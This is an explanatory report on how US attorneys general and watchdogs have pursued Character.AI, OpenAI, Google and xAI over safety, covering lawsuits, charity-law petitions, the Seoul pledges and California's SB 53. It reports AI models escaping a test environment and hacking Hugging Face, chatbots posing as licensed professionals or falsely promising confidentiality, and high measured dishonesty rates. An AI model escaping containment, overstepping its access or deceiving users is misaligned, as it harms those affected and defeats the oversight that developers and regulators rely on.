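Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies on 8 January 2026. The Commonwealth of Kentucky's *Complaint* (2026) also names the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, as defendants.

On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board began an action over a Character.AI character that allegedly presented itself as a licensed doctor. The coalition had hoped for this kind of case when it wrote to licensing boards, but it had sent its complaint to the boards that oversee mental health professionals, and there is no clear evidence that the complaint led to the medical board's action.

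Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Two days later, a coalition of attorneys general gave the fullest account of the states' concerns, telling the court that any sale of the business had to address safety and privacy. They said their investigations had found possible violations, including chatbots that posed as licensed professionals, misrepresentations about safety, and minors' exposure to sexual content and self-harm, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They had tried and failed to agree on terms with the company. Only Kentucky's attorney general had sued it so far.

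The attorneys general said several states had begun investigating after a 2024 wrongful death lawsuit. The lawsuit concerned a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after allegedly becoming dependent on a Character.AI chatbot. This explanation is plausible because the lawsuit came months before the coalition's complaint and alleged far more serious harm. The complaint may still have drawn attention to the false licences, which became one of the states' main concerns.

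California's legislature responded to companion chatbots with SB 243, which took effect in January 2026. The law requires safeguards and gives families a right to sue, as Tech Policy Press reported while the bill was pending.

### What the companies changed

By the time 404 Media reported on the complaint in June 2025, Meta had already changed its chatbots to answer questions about being a "licensed therapist" with a standard script saying they were not licensed. The script appeared even when the character had nothing to do with therapy. Meta seems to have made the change in response to 404 Media's investigation in April, not the complaint.

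Character.AI changed its warnings in October 2024, the month of the first lawsuit over a teenager's death. It later stopped open-ended chats for users under 18. The attorneys general considered this restriction inadequate because it depended on identifying minors correctly and did not cover the Stories feature. They also noted that it was voluntary, so a buyer of the company could reverse it. HireVue's decision to drop facial analysis was also voluntary and reversible.

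Among other conditions, the attorneys general want any buyer to remove characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or lawyers, and to stop making misleading claims about safety or about whether characters are human. Meeting these conditions would give the coalition much of what it asked for. But the attorneys general have only reserved their right to object to a sale, and their notice does not bind a buyer.

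Regulators probably contributed to Character.AI's bankruptcy, but they were not the only cause. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). In court, the company also cited the high cost of developing AI entertainment (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026)).

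The bankruptcy has made the promises of confidentiality more important. In November 2026 a newly formed company offered $10 million for a package that includes the app and its users' chats. The deal depends on a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without new consent from users, according to Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*.

The attorneys general have reserved the right to request a consumer privacy ombudsman, who would advise the court on the sale. But Bot Mutiny points out that this safeguard applies only if a company promised not to transfer its users' data, and that Character.AI's written policy made no such promise. Some of its chatbots did tell users that everything they shared was confidential. To rely on those statements, users would first have to persuade the court that a chatbot's promise counts as the company's own.

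## Petitions over OpenAI's nonprofit safety mission

OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware in December 2015 as a charitable nonprofit that would develop AI for the public's benefit. A state attorney general can enforce a charity's purpose without showing that it misled anyone. This gave OpenAI's critics an option that the groups complaining about Replika and Character.AI lacked, since those groups had to find statements that could mislead a consumer. From January 2024, advocacy groups asked state attorneys general to use this power. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in return for written commitments on safety.

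### How charity law applies to OpenAI

The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) quotes OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, which stated that the company's technology "will benefit the public" and that its property was "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes. OpenAI now describes its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, benefits all of humanity.

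California law treats the assets of a charity operating in the state as a trust for its stated purpose. The attorney general supervises that trust and can sue if the directors let the assets serve another purpose, such as enriching investors. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

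An attorney general who uses these powers doesn't have to prove that an advertisement was misleading or that a claim affected anyone's choices. OpenAI's directors could breach their duty through a decision that no customer hears about. The drawback is the breadth of the nonprofit's purpose. A duty to benefit humanity doesn't specify how long to test a model, and directors who release one early can argue that people benefit from having it sooner. It is easier to show that a charity gave away its assets than that it was careless about safety, which may be why the petitioners wrote so much about money and control.

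Private groups generally cannot enforce a charity's purpose themselves, so they have to ask an attorney general to act.

### What the petitioners alleged

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 9 January and 5 March 2024, and again later that year. Its main argument, according to Public Citizen's *California’s Attorney General Must Investigate OpenAI’s Non-Profit Status and Valuation*, was that OpenAI's for-profit affiliate now effectively controlled the nonprofit. As evidence that OpenAI had abandoned its safety mission, the third letter pointed out that:

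- OpenAI's safety leaders had left, and the company had replaced their team with a group headed by Sam Altman
- the nonprofit's board had not known about a ChatGPT release
- OpenAI was about to release a human-sounding voice feature, which Public Citizen thought contradicted a safety-first mission

The point about the board was probably the most useful legally, because directors cannot supervise a release they don't know about. The others were weaker, because staff leave for many reasons and a charity can release a product that its critics consider unsafe without abandoning its purpose.

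Public Citizen asked Bonta to investigate. If OpenAI no longer served its charitable purpose, the group wanted the state to dissolve the nonprofit and give the value of its assets to another charity, such as a foundation for AI ethics and safety.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan for a public benefit corporation to run its whole business. This is a for-profit company that must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. The nonprofit would become a separate philanthropic body with "no explicit connection to AI safety or security", according to Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the plan.

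On 9 April 2025 the San Francisco Foundation's coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and other foundations sent Bonta a 29-page petition accusing OpenAI of failing to protect its charitable assets over several years. In 2019 OpenAI had moved its staff, research and computing resources into a for-profit company. The coalition conceded that this was technically acceptable because the nonprofit's board controlled the new company. But it argued that the board's control had failed in November 2023, when the directors tried to fire Altman. The San Francisco Foundation said the directors acted partly because Altman had been dishonest about safety processes. It said people with a financial interest in OpenAI then overturned the decision and forced out directors who cared about the mission.

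This was the coalition's best evidence on safety because it described a board that had tried to use its power and could not. However, the board kept its legal authority over the business throughout, and directors do not necessarily breach their duty by reversing a decision under pressure.

The coalition also objected that OpenAI had removed from its stated purpose a commitment to open source its technology. This objection had little to do with safety, and the coalition acknowledged in its petition that there is "reason for concern about open source AI". The original commitment was only to open source technology "when applicable".

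The San Francisco Foundation's coalition wanted Bonta to sue. It asked him to halt the restructuring, establish the full value of OpenAI's charitable assets and transfer them to one or more nonprofits with independent boards. There was a precedent from the 1990s, when nonprofit health providers became for-profit companies and California regulators demanded that the charitable assets, worth billions of dollars, go to new independent foundations.

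Not For Private Gain, whose organisers included former OpenAI employee Page Hedley, had urged the attorneys general to block the restructuring, according to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*. The group cared more about who would control OpenAI's safety decisions than about what would happen to its money. Not For Private Gain (2026) later called oversight of the business the nonprofit's "most important, most at-risk, and least visible function".

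### OpenAI changes its plan

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would control the new corporation after all. On 15 May OpenAI (2025) wrote to Bonta in response to a petition, apparently the San Francisco Foundation's. It said that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations" and that many of the petition's legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts". It added that Elon Musk, a co-founder, was already litigating some of them in his suit against the company. It addressed the extent of Bonta's authority only in a footnote.

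The new plan addressed the petitioners' most serious objection, that the nonprofit would lose all control. It did not address the argument that the nonprofit's control had proved ineffective when the board tried to use it in November 2023.

### The September 2025 warning

While reviewing the new plan, Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, met OpenAI's lawyers in Wilmington, Delaware, and on 5 September 2025 sent the company a letter describing "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children and teenagers. According to WBOC, the attorneys general cited reports of dangerous conversations between chatbots and users, and the suicide of a young Californian.

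The attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote that "the recent deaths are unacceptable," according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025). WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* reported that they told OpenAI that ensuring the safe deployment of AI "is mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce it.

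A week earlier, 44 attorneys general had warned OpenAI and other companies about chatbots and children. Bonta and Jennings could go further because OpenAI was a charity. They could treat the deaths as a sign that it was neglecting its purpose, without having to find a statement in which OpenAI had told parents that ChatGPT was safe. OpenAI also needed them not to oppose its restructuring at the time. In their letter, they warned OpenAI but did not conclude that it had broken the law.

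### The October 2025 agreements

Bonta and OpenAI signed an agreement dated 27 October 2025, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The next day Jennings announced a "Statement of No Objection" with very similar terms. The main ones on safety are:

- When the for-profit corporation's directors deal with safety and security, they must consider only the mission. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
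- The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. A contract gives it an "effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety.
- The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the for-profit corporation but can attend all its board meetings.

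Suppose a new model passes the tests in OpenAI's safety framework, but the committee doubts the tests were good enough, and a competitor is about to launch a similar product. The directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could consider what a delay would cost shareholders. OpenAI's directors must ignore that cost, and the committee can stop the release even though the model passed.

It would be hard to show that directors had broken the rule about considering only the mission. Outsiders cannot see what directors considered, and directors could probably find a mission-related reason for most releases. OpenAI has also not said publicly what it counts as a "safety and security" issue, as Not For Private Gain has pointed out, and some decisions, such as when to launch a product, involve both safety and commercial interests.

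The committee's powers were not new either. The memorandum refers to a September 2024 board resolution and to "current practice", so Bonta and Jennings mostly preserved an existing arrangement. Preserving it was still worthwhile, because under its original plan OpenAI could have left the nonprofit with no role in safety. OpenAI must now tell Bonta in advance about any material change to the committee's authority.

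The memorandum works somewhat like an FTC consent order. Neither side can end it alone, and a San Francisco court resolves disputes. Senior people from the corporation must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and the nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the corporation's mission or control. But unlike an FTC order, the memorandum sets no penalty for violations. The petitioners are not parties to it, so they cannot enforce it.

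Critics doubted that the nonprofit would use its powers. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never been known to impose its values on the business. A legal scholar interviewed for Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) thought the deal gave the safety committee a "pretty active role", but considered the overlap between the two boards a big question. OpenAI had said that every member of the nonprofit's board would also serve on the for-profit's, some as observers, so most of the nonprofit directors supervising the business would also be running it for shareholders.

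### How much the petitioners got

| Request | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Public Citizen: dissolve the nonprofit if it no longer served its purpose, and give its assets to other charities | The nonprofit continues, with a stake in the business worth close to $200 billion by September 2026 |
| San Francisco Foundation: sue to halt the restructuring | Neither attorney general sued, and OpenAI restructured under its revised plan |
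| San Francisco Foundation: account for the full value of the charitable assets | Delaware hired an independent financial adviser; California relied on information from OpenAI, including that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit |
| San Francisco Foundation: move the assets to nonprofits with independent boards | The assets stayed with OpenAI's nonprofit, and most of its directors also sit on the for-profit's board |
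| Not For Private Gain: block the restructuring | It went ahead, but the nonprofit kept its power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors, and its authority over safety |

The petitioners failed to get an independent charity or a lawsuit. They gained much more on safety, at least on paper, when measured against OpenAI's December 2024 plan. Not For Private Gain still called the restructuring "a major loss for the public".

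It is hard to tell how much of this the petitions caused. The Delaware Department of Justice says its review began on 9 October 2024 in response to news of OpenAI's plans. It credits the change of plan to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta, and mentions no petitioner. An attorney general's press release is likely to emphasise the office's own work, but Jennings had already been reviewing the restructuring for six months when the San Francisco Foundation's coalition filed its petition with Bonta.

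The evidence of influence is better in California. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said his office had been investigating for "the last year and a half". That would put the start of the investigation around April 2024, soon after Public Citizen's second letter and about six months before Delaware's investigation. But "a year and a half" is a round figure, and Bonta said the investigation was about the restructuring, while Public Citizen had complained about OpenAI's existing conduct.

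OpenAI changed its plan the month after the coalition filed its petition, so the petition may have added to the pressure. But the two attorneys general already had a great deal of leverage.

OpenAI wanted assurance that neither office would sue to stop the deal, and that need probably mattered more than any petition. The petitions provided legal arguments against the original plan and may have made it politically harder to approve, but the two offices seem to have been mainly responsible for the safety terms.

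The process took about 21 months from Public Citizen's first letter to the agreements.

### The September 2026 review

Bonta promised to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI after the deal. Not For Private Gain has also monitored the company, and in September 2026 it published a review of 20 commitments OpenAI made in the two agreements.

| Status | Number | Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Californian headquarters; nonprofit control; unchanged mission; published charter; committee's power to halt releases |
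| Presumed compliant | 8 | Directors' duties to the mission; charitable assets in California; nonprofit approval of major changes; committee's approval right; chair's access to meetings; meetings with the attorneys general; advance notice; directors' training |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission on safety; staff and resources for the nonprofit; a majority of independent directors |
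| Uncertain | 1 | Governance policies and independent board committees |
| Not yet due | 2 | A second nonprofit-only director; the first annual report |

"Presumed compliant" means little more than that Not For Private Gain found no sign of a violation. Some of these commitments concern private matters, such as what happens at meetings with the attorneys general. Others apply only in particular circumstances, such as when OpenAI must give notice before certain changes, and nobody outside the company knows of any such change. The contract that gives the safety committee its approval right is not public, so the coalition could not check whether it is still in force. Bonta can check, because OpenAI must send him the contract and any material amendments.

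The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's sworn testimony in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. He said that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. This counts against Weissman's claim that the nonprofit's control is illusory. But in the passages the coalition quotes, Kolter did not explain which models the committee delayed or why.

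The three "potentially noncompliant" ratings are open to challenge. Not For Private Gain questioned whether directors were considering only the mission. Its doubts were based on safety incidents during the year, above all the one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. A serious failure may show that OpenAI was careless without showing that directors put money before safety.

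The concern about resources has more support. The committee consists of part-time board members, and the coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the business. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the corporation "ensures safety". However, under the agreement, the corporation only has to provide what the nonprofit reasonably requires, and the nonprofit's board makes the final decision on what that is. If the board has never asked for oversight staff, the corporation may have complied with the agreement while the nonprofit neglected its oversight role.

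As for independence, Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, but several others have business ties to it, including two who joined in July 2026 and run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The memorandum lets the corporation's own board decide whether such ties compromise a director's judgement, so they are better grounds for criticising the agreement than for criticising OpenAI's compliance with it.

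The *OpenAI Report Card*, a website that grades the company on its first year under the deal, accuses OpenAI of removing "safety" from its mission statement during the restructuring. But Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI compliant with its commitment on the mission, since the company had not publicly changed it after the restructuring. Both could be right, because the memorandum protects the mission as it stood in the certificate of incorporation when OpenAI restructured.

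### The two October 2026 deadlines

By late October 2026, OpenAI needed a second director, besides Kolter, who served only on the nonprofit's board. On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who also joined the safety committee. The *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that this met the deadline but calls it the bare minimum, because nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards.

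The wording of the California memorandum leaves some doubt about whether Christiano's appointment satisfied it. The memorandum requires "at least one current NFP director", meaning a director of the nonprofit, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano was not a director when Bonta and OpenAI signed it. Read literally, the term required an existing director to leave the for-profit's board, which would have reduced the overlap between the boards. Adding Christiano left every overlapping director in place. Delaware's version requires only that two of the nonprofit's directors stay off the for-profit's board, and OpenAI clearly met it. Bonta does not appear to have objected to the appointment.

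Christiano's appointment may matter more for the committee's expertise than for the numbers. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

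The annual report is supposed to provide some of that verification. The corporation must publish "fully public reports at least annually" on its progress towards the mission, and Not For Private Gain expected the first around the anniversary of the restructuring in late October. OpenAI does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. More than 13 months have passed since the restructuring, so the report is late on the more natural reading of the agreement, though OpenAI could argue that the agreement sets no exact date and that a report by the end of the year would be on time. The coalition had asked OpenAI to explain in the report when the committee had delayed models, what staff the committee had and what it knew before the Hugging Face incident.

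### California sues under other laws

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI's nonprofit and its corporation over the Hugging Face incident. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not its charity law. He alleged, among other things, that OpenAI's public assurances about its safeguards were misleading, the kind of claim that advocacy groups bring to the FTC.

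Bonta may have preferred these laws because the unfair competition law carries penalties and the memorandum does not. It is also easier to compare OpenAI's public statements with its conduct than to prove what its directors considered when they made a decision.

The suit also gives some reason to doubt the "presumed compliant" ratings. Under the memorandum, OpenAI must give Bonta's office timely information about its operations for their regular meetings. In the complaint, Bonta accused the company of stonewalling his investigation and answering subpoenas mostly with public material. OpenAI could have done this while attending every scheduled meeting, but the accusation suggests that Bonta has been getting less information than outsiders assumed from the agreement.

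OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports on the incident, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

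## Watchdog records of missed safety pledges at Google and xAI

In 2025 watchdogs accused Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, of breaking safety pledges made at an international summit. The watchdogs published their evidence and left it to journalists and politicians to press the companies. Nobody appears to have filed a complaint with a regulator in either case. Critics also could not ask a state to enforce a founding mission, as OpenAI's critics did, because neither company is a charity.

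Google and xAI had both signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the sixteen original signatories agreed, among other things, to:

- publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France
- assess the risks of their most capable models before deploying them
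- explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders help to assess those risks

The governments described these commitments as voluntary and named nobody to enforce them. The text also doesn't define "deploying" or state how soon after a release a company must publish its safety results, and Google later benefited from both omissions.

### How watchdogs document a missed pledge

The Midas Project, a nonprofit founded in early 2024, compares AI companies' published policies with their conduct. In February 2025, as the deadline for safety frameworks passed, it rated the sixteen companies on five parts of the Seoul pledge. The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of them, including xAI, Meta and Mistral AI, had fallen short on at least one part. The group now also runs Watchtower, a dashboard that records changes to safety policies and alleged violations of them.

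Watchdogs first save a copy of the pledge, with its date and exact wording, because a company can edit or remove a web page without notice. They then keep checking the page for changes. *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, links to copies of a Google safety document that the Internet Archive saved on 17 April and 2 May 2025. The copies show that Google added a reference to outside testers between those dates. Software can automate these checks. Open Terms Archive, for example, has captured the policies of 12 generative AI services twice a day since November 2025.

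The watchdog compares each model release with the company's promise in force on that day. Google published its safety framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). It revised the framework again in April 2026. A watchdog that used the wrong version could accuse Google of breaking a rule it had not yet adopted.

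### Gemini 2.5 Pro arrives without a safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, saying that it beat rival models on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Google usually describes its safety tests in a document called a model card, but it did not publish one with this model. PauseAI's timeline and reports in Fortune and TIME give the dates of what followed:

- On 2 April, Google told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".
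- On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no report because the release was "experimental".
- On 16 April, 22 days after the release, Google published a short model card that did not mention outside testers.
- On 28 April, Google added a 17-page document, which reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. It mentioned outside testers without naming them.
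- In late June, Google published a longer technical report, which still did not name them.

Google had made similar promises elsewhere. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) also cited a code of conduct from the G7 group of wealthy democracies and commitments that Google made at the White House in July 2023. The White House pledge was probably the most relevant, because Google had agreed to publish reports on major new models and to include the safety evaluations.

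PauseAI's British branch relied on the Seoul commitments instead. On 29 August it published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini. Sixty parliamentarians had signed by then, and PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, set a timetable for future safety reports, and name the government agencies and outside testers involved in each release.

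Other companies had also released models with late or thin safety reports. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that the group had focused on Google, whose DeepMind lab has its headquarters in London, because it was nearby.

### Google's defence

Doshi argued that an experimental release lets Google collect feedback from a limited group before the full launch, when it would publish the model card. But Google had already offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users and had said it wanted to reach more people "asap". PauseAI UK replied, correctly by the ordinary meaning of the word, that a system open to anyone on the internet "has been deployed in every meaningful sense".

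Google changed its argument when it published the model card in April. It called the product a "preview" and said a fuller report would come "once per model family", according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). Google also called the suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate".

Even if PauseAI had won the argument about deployment, it would not have proved its case. The Seoul commitments require a company to assess a model before deploying it, which Google said it had done, but they don't require a report on the day of release. PauseAI seems to have recognised this, since it accused Google of violating only the "spirit" of the commitment to assess risks.

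PauseAI had a better case on the commitment to explain how outsiders were involved. For five months, Google did not say whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had examined this one, even though reporters had asked. After the letter, Google told TIME that the institute and outside experts, including the AI testing company Apollo Research, had received the model. But it said it had given the model to the institute only after the public release.

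The letter's most useful result was an answer from Google that journalists had failed to get in April and that partly supported the critics. Google still maintained that it was "fulfilling" its public commitments. Their text sets no deadline for an explanation, so Google could say it had now given one.

### What a complaint against Google would have lacked

PauseAI UK addressed its letter to Google, and no one appears to have filed a complaint over Gemini 2.5 Pro. PauseAI described the Seoul commitments as "not enforced in any jurisdiction". Britain might have had stronger rules by then, because Peter Kyle, later the technology secretary, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. But TIME noted that the government's plans to regulate AI had been delayed.

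An American group could still have argued to the FTC that Google had deceived consumers by breaking a public promise. EPIC made that argument successfully over Google Buzz, but that promise was in a notice to Gmail users. Google made the Seoul pledge to governments, and few people choosing a chatbot are likely to have read it, so Google could have disputed that the pledge mattered to consumers. It could also have pointed out that the pledge sets no publication deadline.

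A complaint based on Google's reply to the letter would probably also have been weak, though the reply contained a more promising statement. Google said that its models undergo safety checks "as part of our development process", "including by UK AISI", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". This is a specific claim about safety, and a reader could easily take it to mean that the institute had tested the model before its public release. On Google's own account, that natural reading is wrong. But Google made the statement to journalists, and it told TIME the actual order of events.

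### xAI misses its own deadline

xAI's pledge did include a date. On 10 February 2025, when the signatories' frameworks were due, xAI (2025) published a draft and wrote: "We plan to release an updated version of this policy within three months." It expected the draft to apply only to "future models not currently in development", so even a finished version might not have covered the Grok chatbots people were already using.

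The Midas Project counted three months from that date and pointed out that xAI had missed its deadline of 10 May. TechCrunch covered the lapse on 13 May (Wiggers, 2025, *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*), and xAI had not acknowledged it by then. A second version of the draft, dated 20 February, contains the same sentence about three months. Counting from that date would put the deadline at 20 May, which xAI also missed.

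In July, xAI released Grok 4, a new flagship model, without a safety report (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). The company published its framework on 20 August, 102 days after 10 May. The Midas Project's newsletter later described the framework as six months late, which is also correct counting from the Seoul deadline in February.

Nobody appears to have complained to a regulator about the delay, and a complaint would have had little chance of success. Missing a target date does not show that xAI misrepresented its plans when it announced them, and no law at the time required the company to publish a framework. An advocacy group would also have struggled to find a customer who had chosen Grok because of a draft policy that might never apply to it.

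### A limit on dishonesty

The August framework included a numerical limit, which was much easier for watchdogs to check. The limit was based on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. xAI (2025) said that its criterion for deploying a system was a dishonesty rate "of less than 1 out of 2". This limit is lenient, since a model could lie in 49% of cases and pass.

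About a week later, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a rate of 71.9%. AI Lab Watch, another watchdog, noticed the discrepancy. Drew reported it that autumn in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, just after California enacted SB 53, its law on safety frameworks. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replied in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article in the Midas Project's newsletter, that the risk of losing control may be greater with coding models because they can act with some independence.

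xAI's framework does not exempt coding models from the limit. It does say that for a "particular modality and/or type of release", the benefits may outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies. xAI could have relied on this clause, although its only example is giving a model with dangerous hacking abilities to trusted defenders. That is quite different from putting a coding tool on the market.

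Of all the incidents at Google and xAI in 2025, this would have been the best basis for a complaint. xAI had published a specific rule, and the evidence that it broke the rule came from company documents. There is no sign that anyone filed a complaint. A complainant would have had to persuade the FTC that programmers choosing a coding tool cared about the limit, and xAI would have pointed to the clause about benefits. SB 53 could not have supported a complaint either, because it did not take effect until January 2026.

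In a version of its framework dated 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) kept the limit and declared that the framework complied with California's SB 53. That law requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so breaking the limit now carried a legal risk. By then xAI had released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate" but presumably means a dishonesty rate, since she says it fell just below the limit.

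xAI (2026) dropped the limit six months later, along with its other numerical limits on deployment, in the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026. The new framework also no longer mentions the California law by name. It says xAI will release a model only if the company determines that the risks are "acceptable". A watchdog can compare 71.9% with 50%, but it can't check a release against "acceptable" without knowing how xAI made the judgement. Under the Seoul commitments, companies are supposed to explain such changes publicly, but the new framework does not appear to give a reason for this one.

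xAI is not alone in this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading companies' frameworks had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds. Watchdogs may be adding to the problem, because they can most easily catch the companies that make precise promises. A company can avoid an embarrassing entry on a tracker by keeping its promises, but also by making vaguer ones.

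### What the Midas Project records now

By 2026 Watchtower's entries covered Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Gallagher. The Google entry concerns an update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode on 12 February 2026. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance", and this update very likely met that condition.

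Google first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It then said that further evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this unannounced model. The timing makes that plausible but does not prove it. Even if she is right, Google may have kept its promise, because the commitment she quotes is to evaluate the model, not to publish the results. Only Google has the records that would show whether it did.

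The entry on Anthropic records that in February 2026 the company withdrew its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Anthropic made the change in a published policy, so an advocacy group could not easily call it deceptive without showing that customers had relied on the old commitment and did not know it was gone.

Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such disputes before a model goes on sale. The Midas Project can ask a company for an explanation and publish the answer, but it cannot force the company to release its test results. The group's allegation about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had a firmer legal basis than its entries on Google, because the group argued that OpenAI had violated SB 53.

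## The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation under California's SB 53

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Within days the Midas Project alleged that the company had broken California law by skipping safeguards its own framework required. Google and xAI had made their Seoul pledges voluntarily, so critics could do little more than embarrass them, but California could fine OpenAI if the allegation was right. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the case could become the first test of the law. OpenAI denied any violation, and the dispute was largely about one entry in a table.

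### How SB 53 makes a framework enforceable

SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control.

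A framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the company identifies dangerous models, what safeguards it applies and how it manages the risk that a model will get around oversight during internal use. But the company chooses the thresholds and the safeguards. Gallagher reports that the policy analyst Dean Ball has argued this flexibility may be a strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. But Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law sets a very low floor, which amounts to adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it.

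A company may also change its framework at any time. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and of the other steps it took under the framework. Watchdogs can compare these summaries with the commitments in the framework.

The law separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the company manages that risk, and whether it follows its framework. It exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The exemption covers only statements, so a company that honestly misread its own framework might escape liability for saying it had complied, but could still be liable for failing to comply.

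The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The law does not specify how to count violations, so a month without a promised safeguard might be one violation or many.

SB 53 is a much better law than Section 5 for a group that wants to challenge a broken safety promise. The group doesn't have to argue that the promise misled consumers or affected what they bought, and a company can owe a penalty for its first violation. Proving a violation is still a problem. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis, but the enacted law does not. It does protect employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a suspected violation to the attorney general. From January 2027, the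 attorney general must give the legislature an anonymised report on these disclosures each year.

### What the Midas Project alleged

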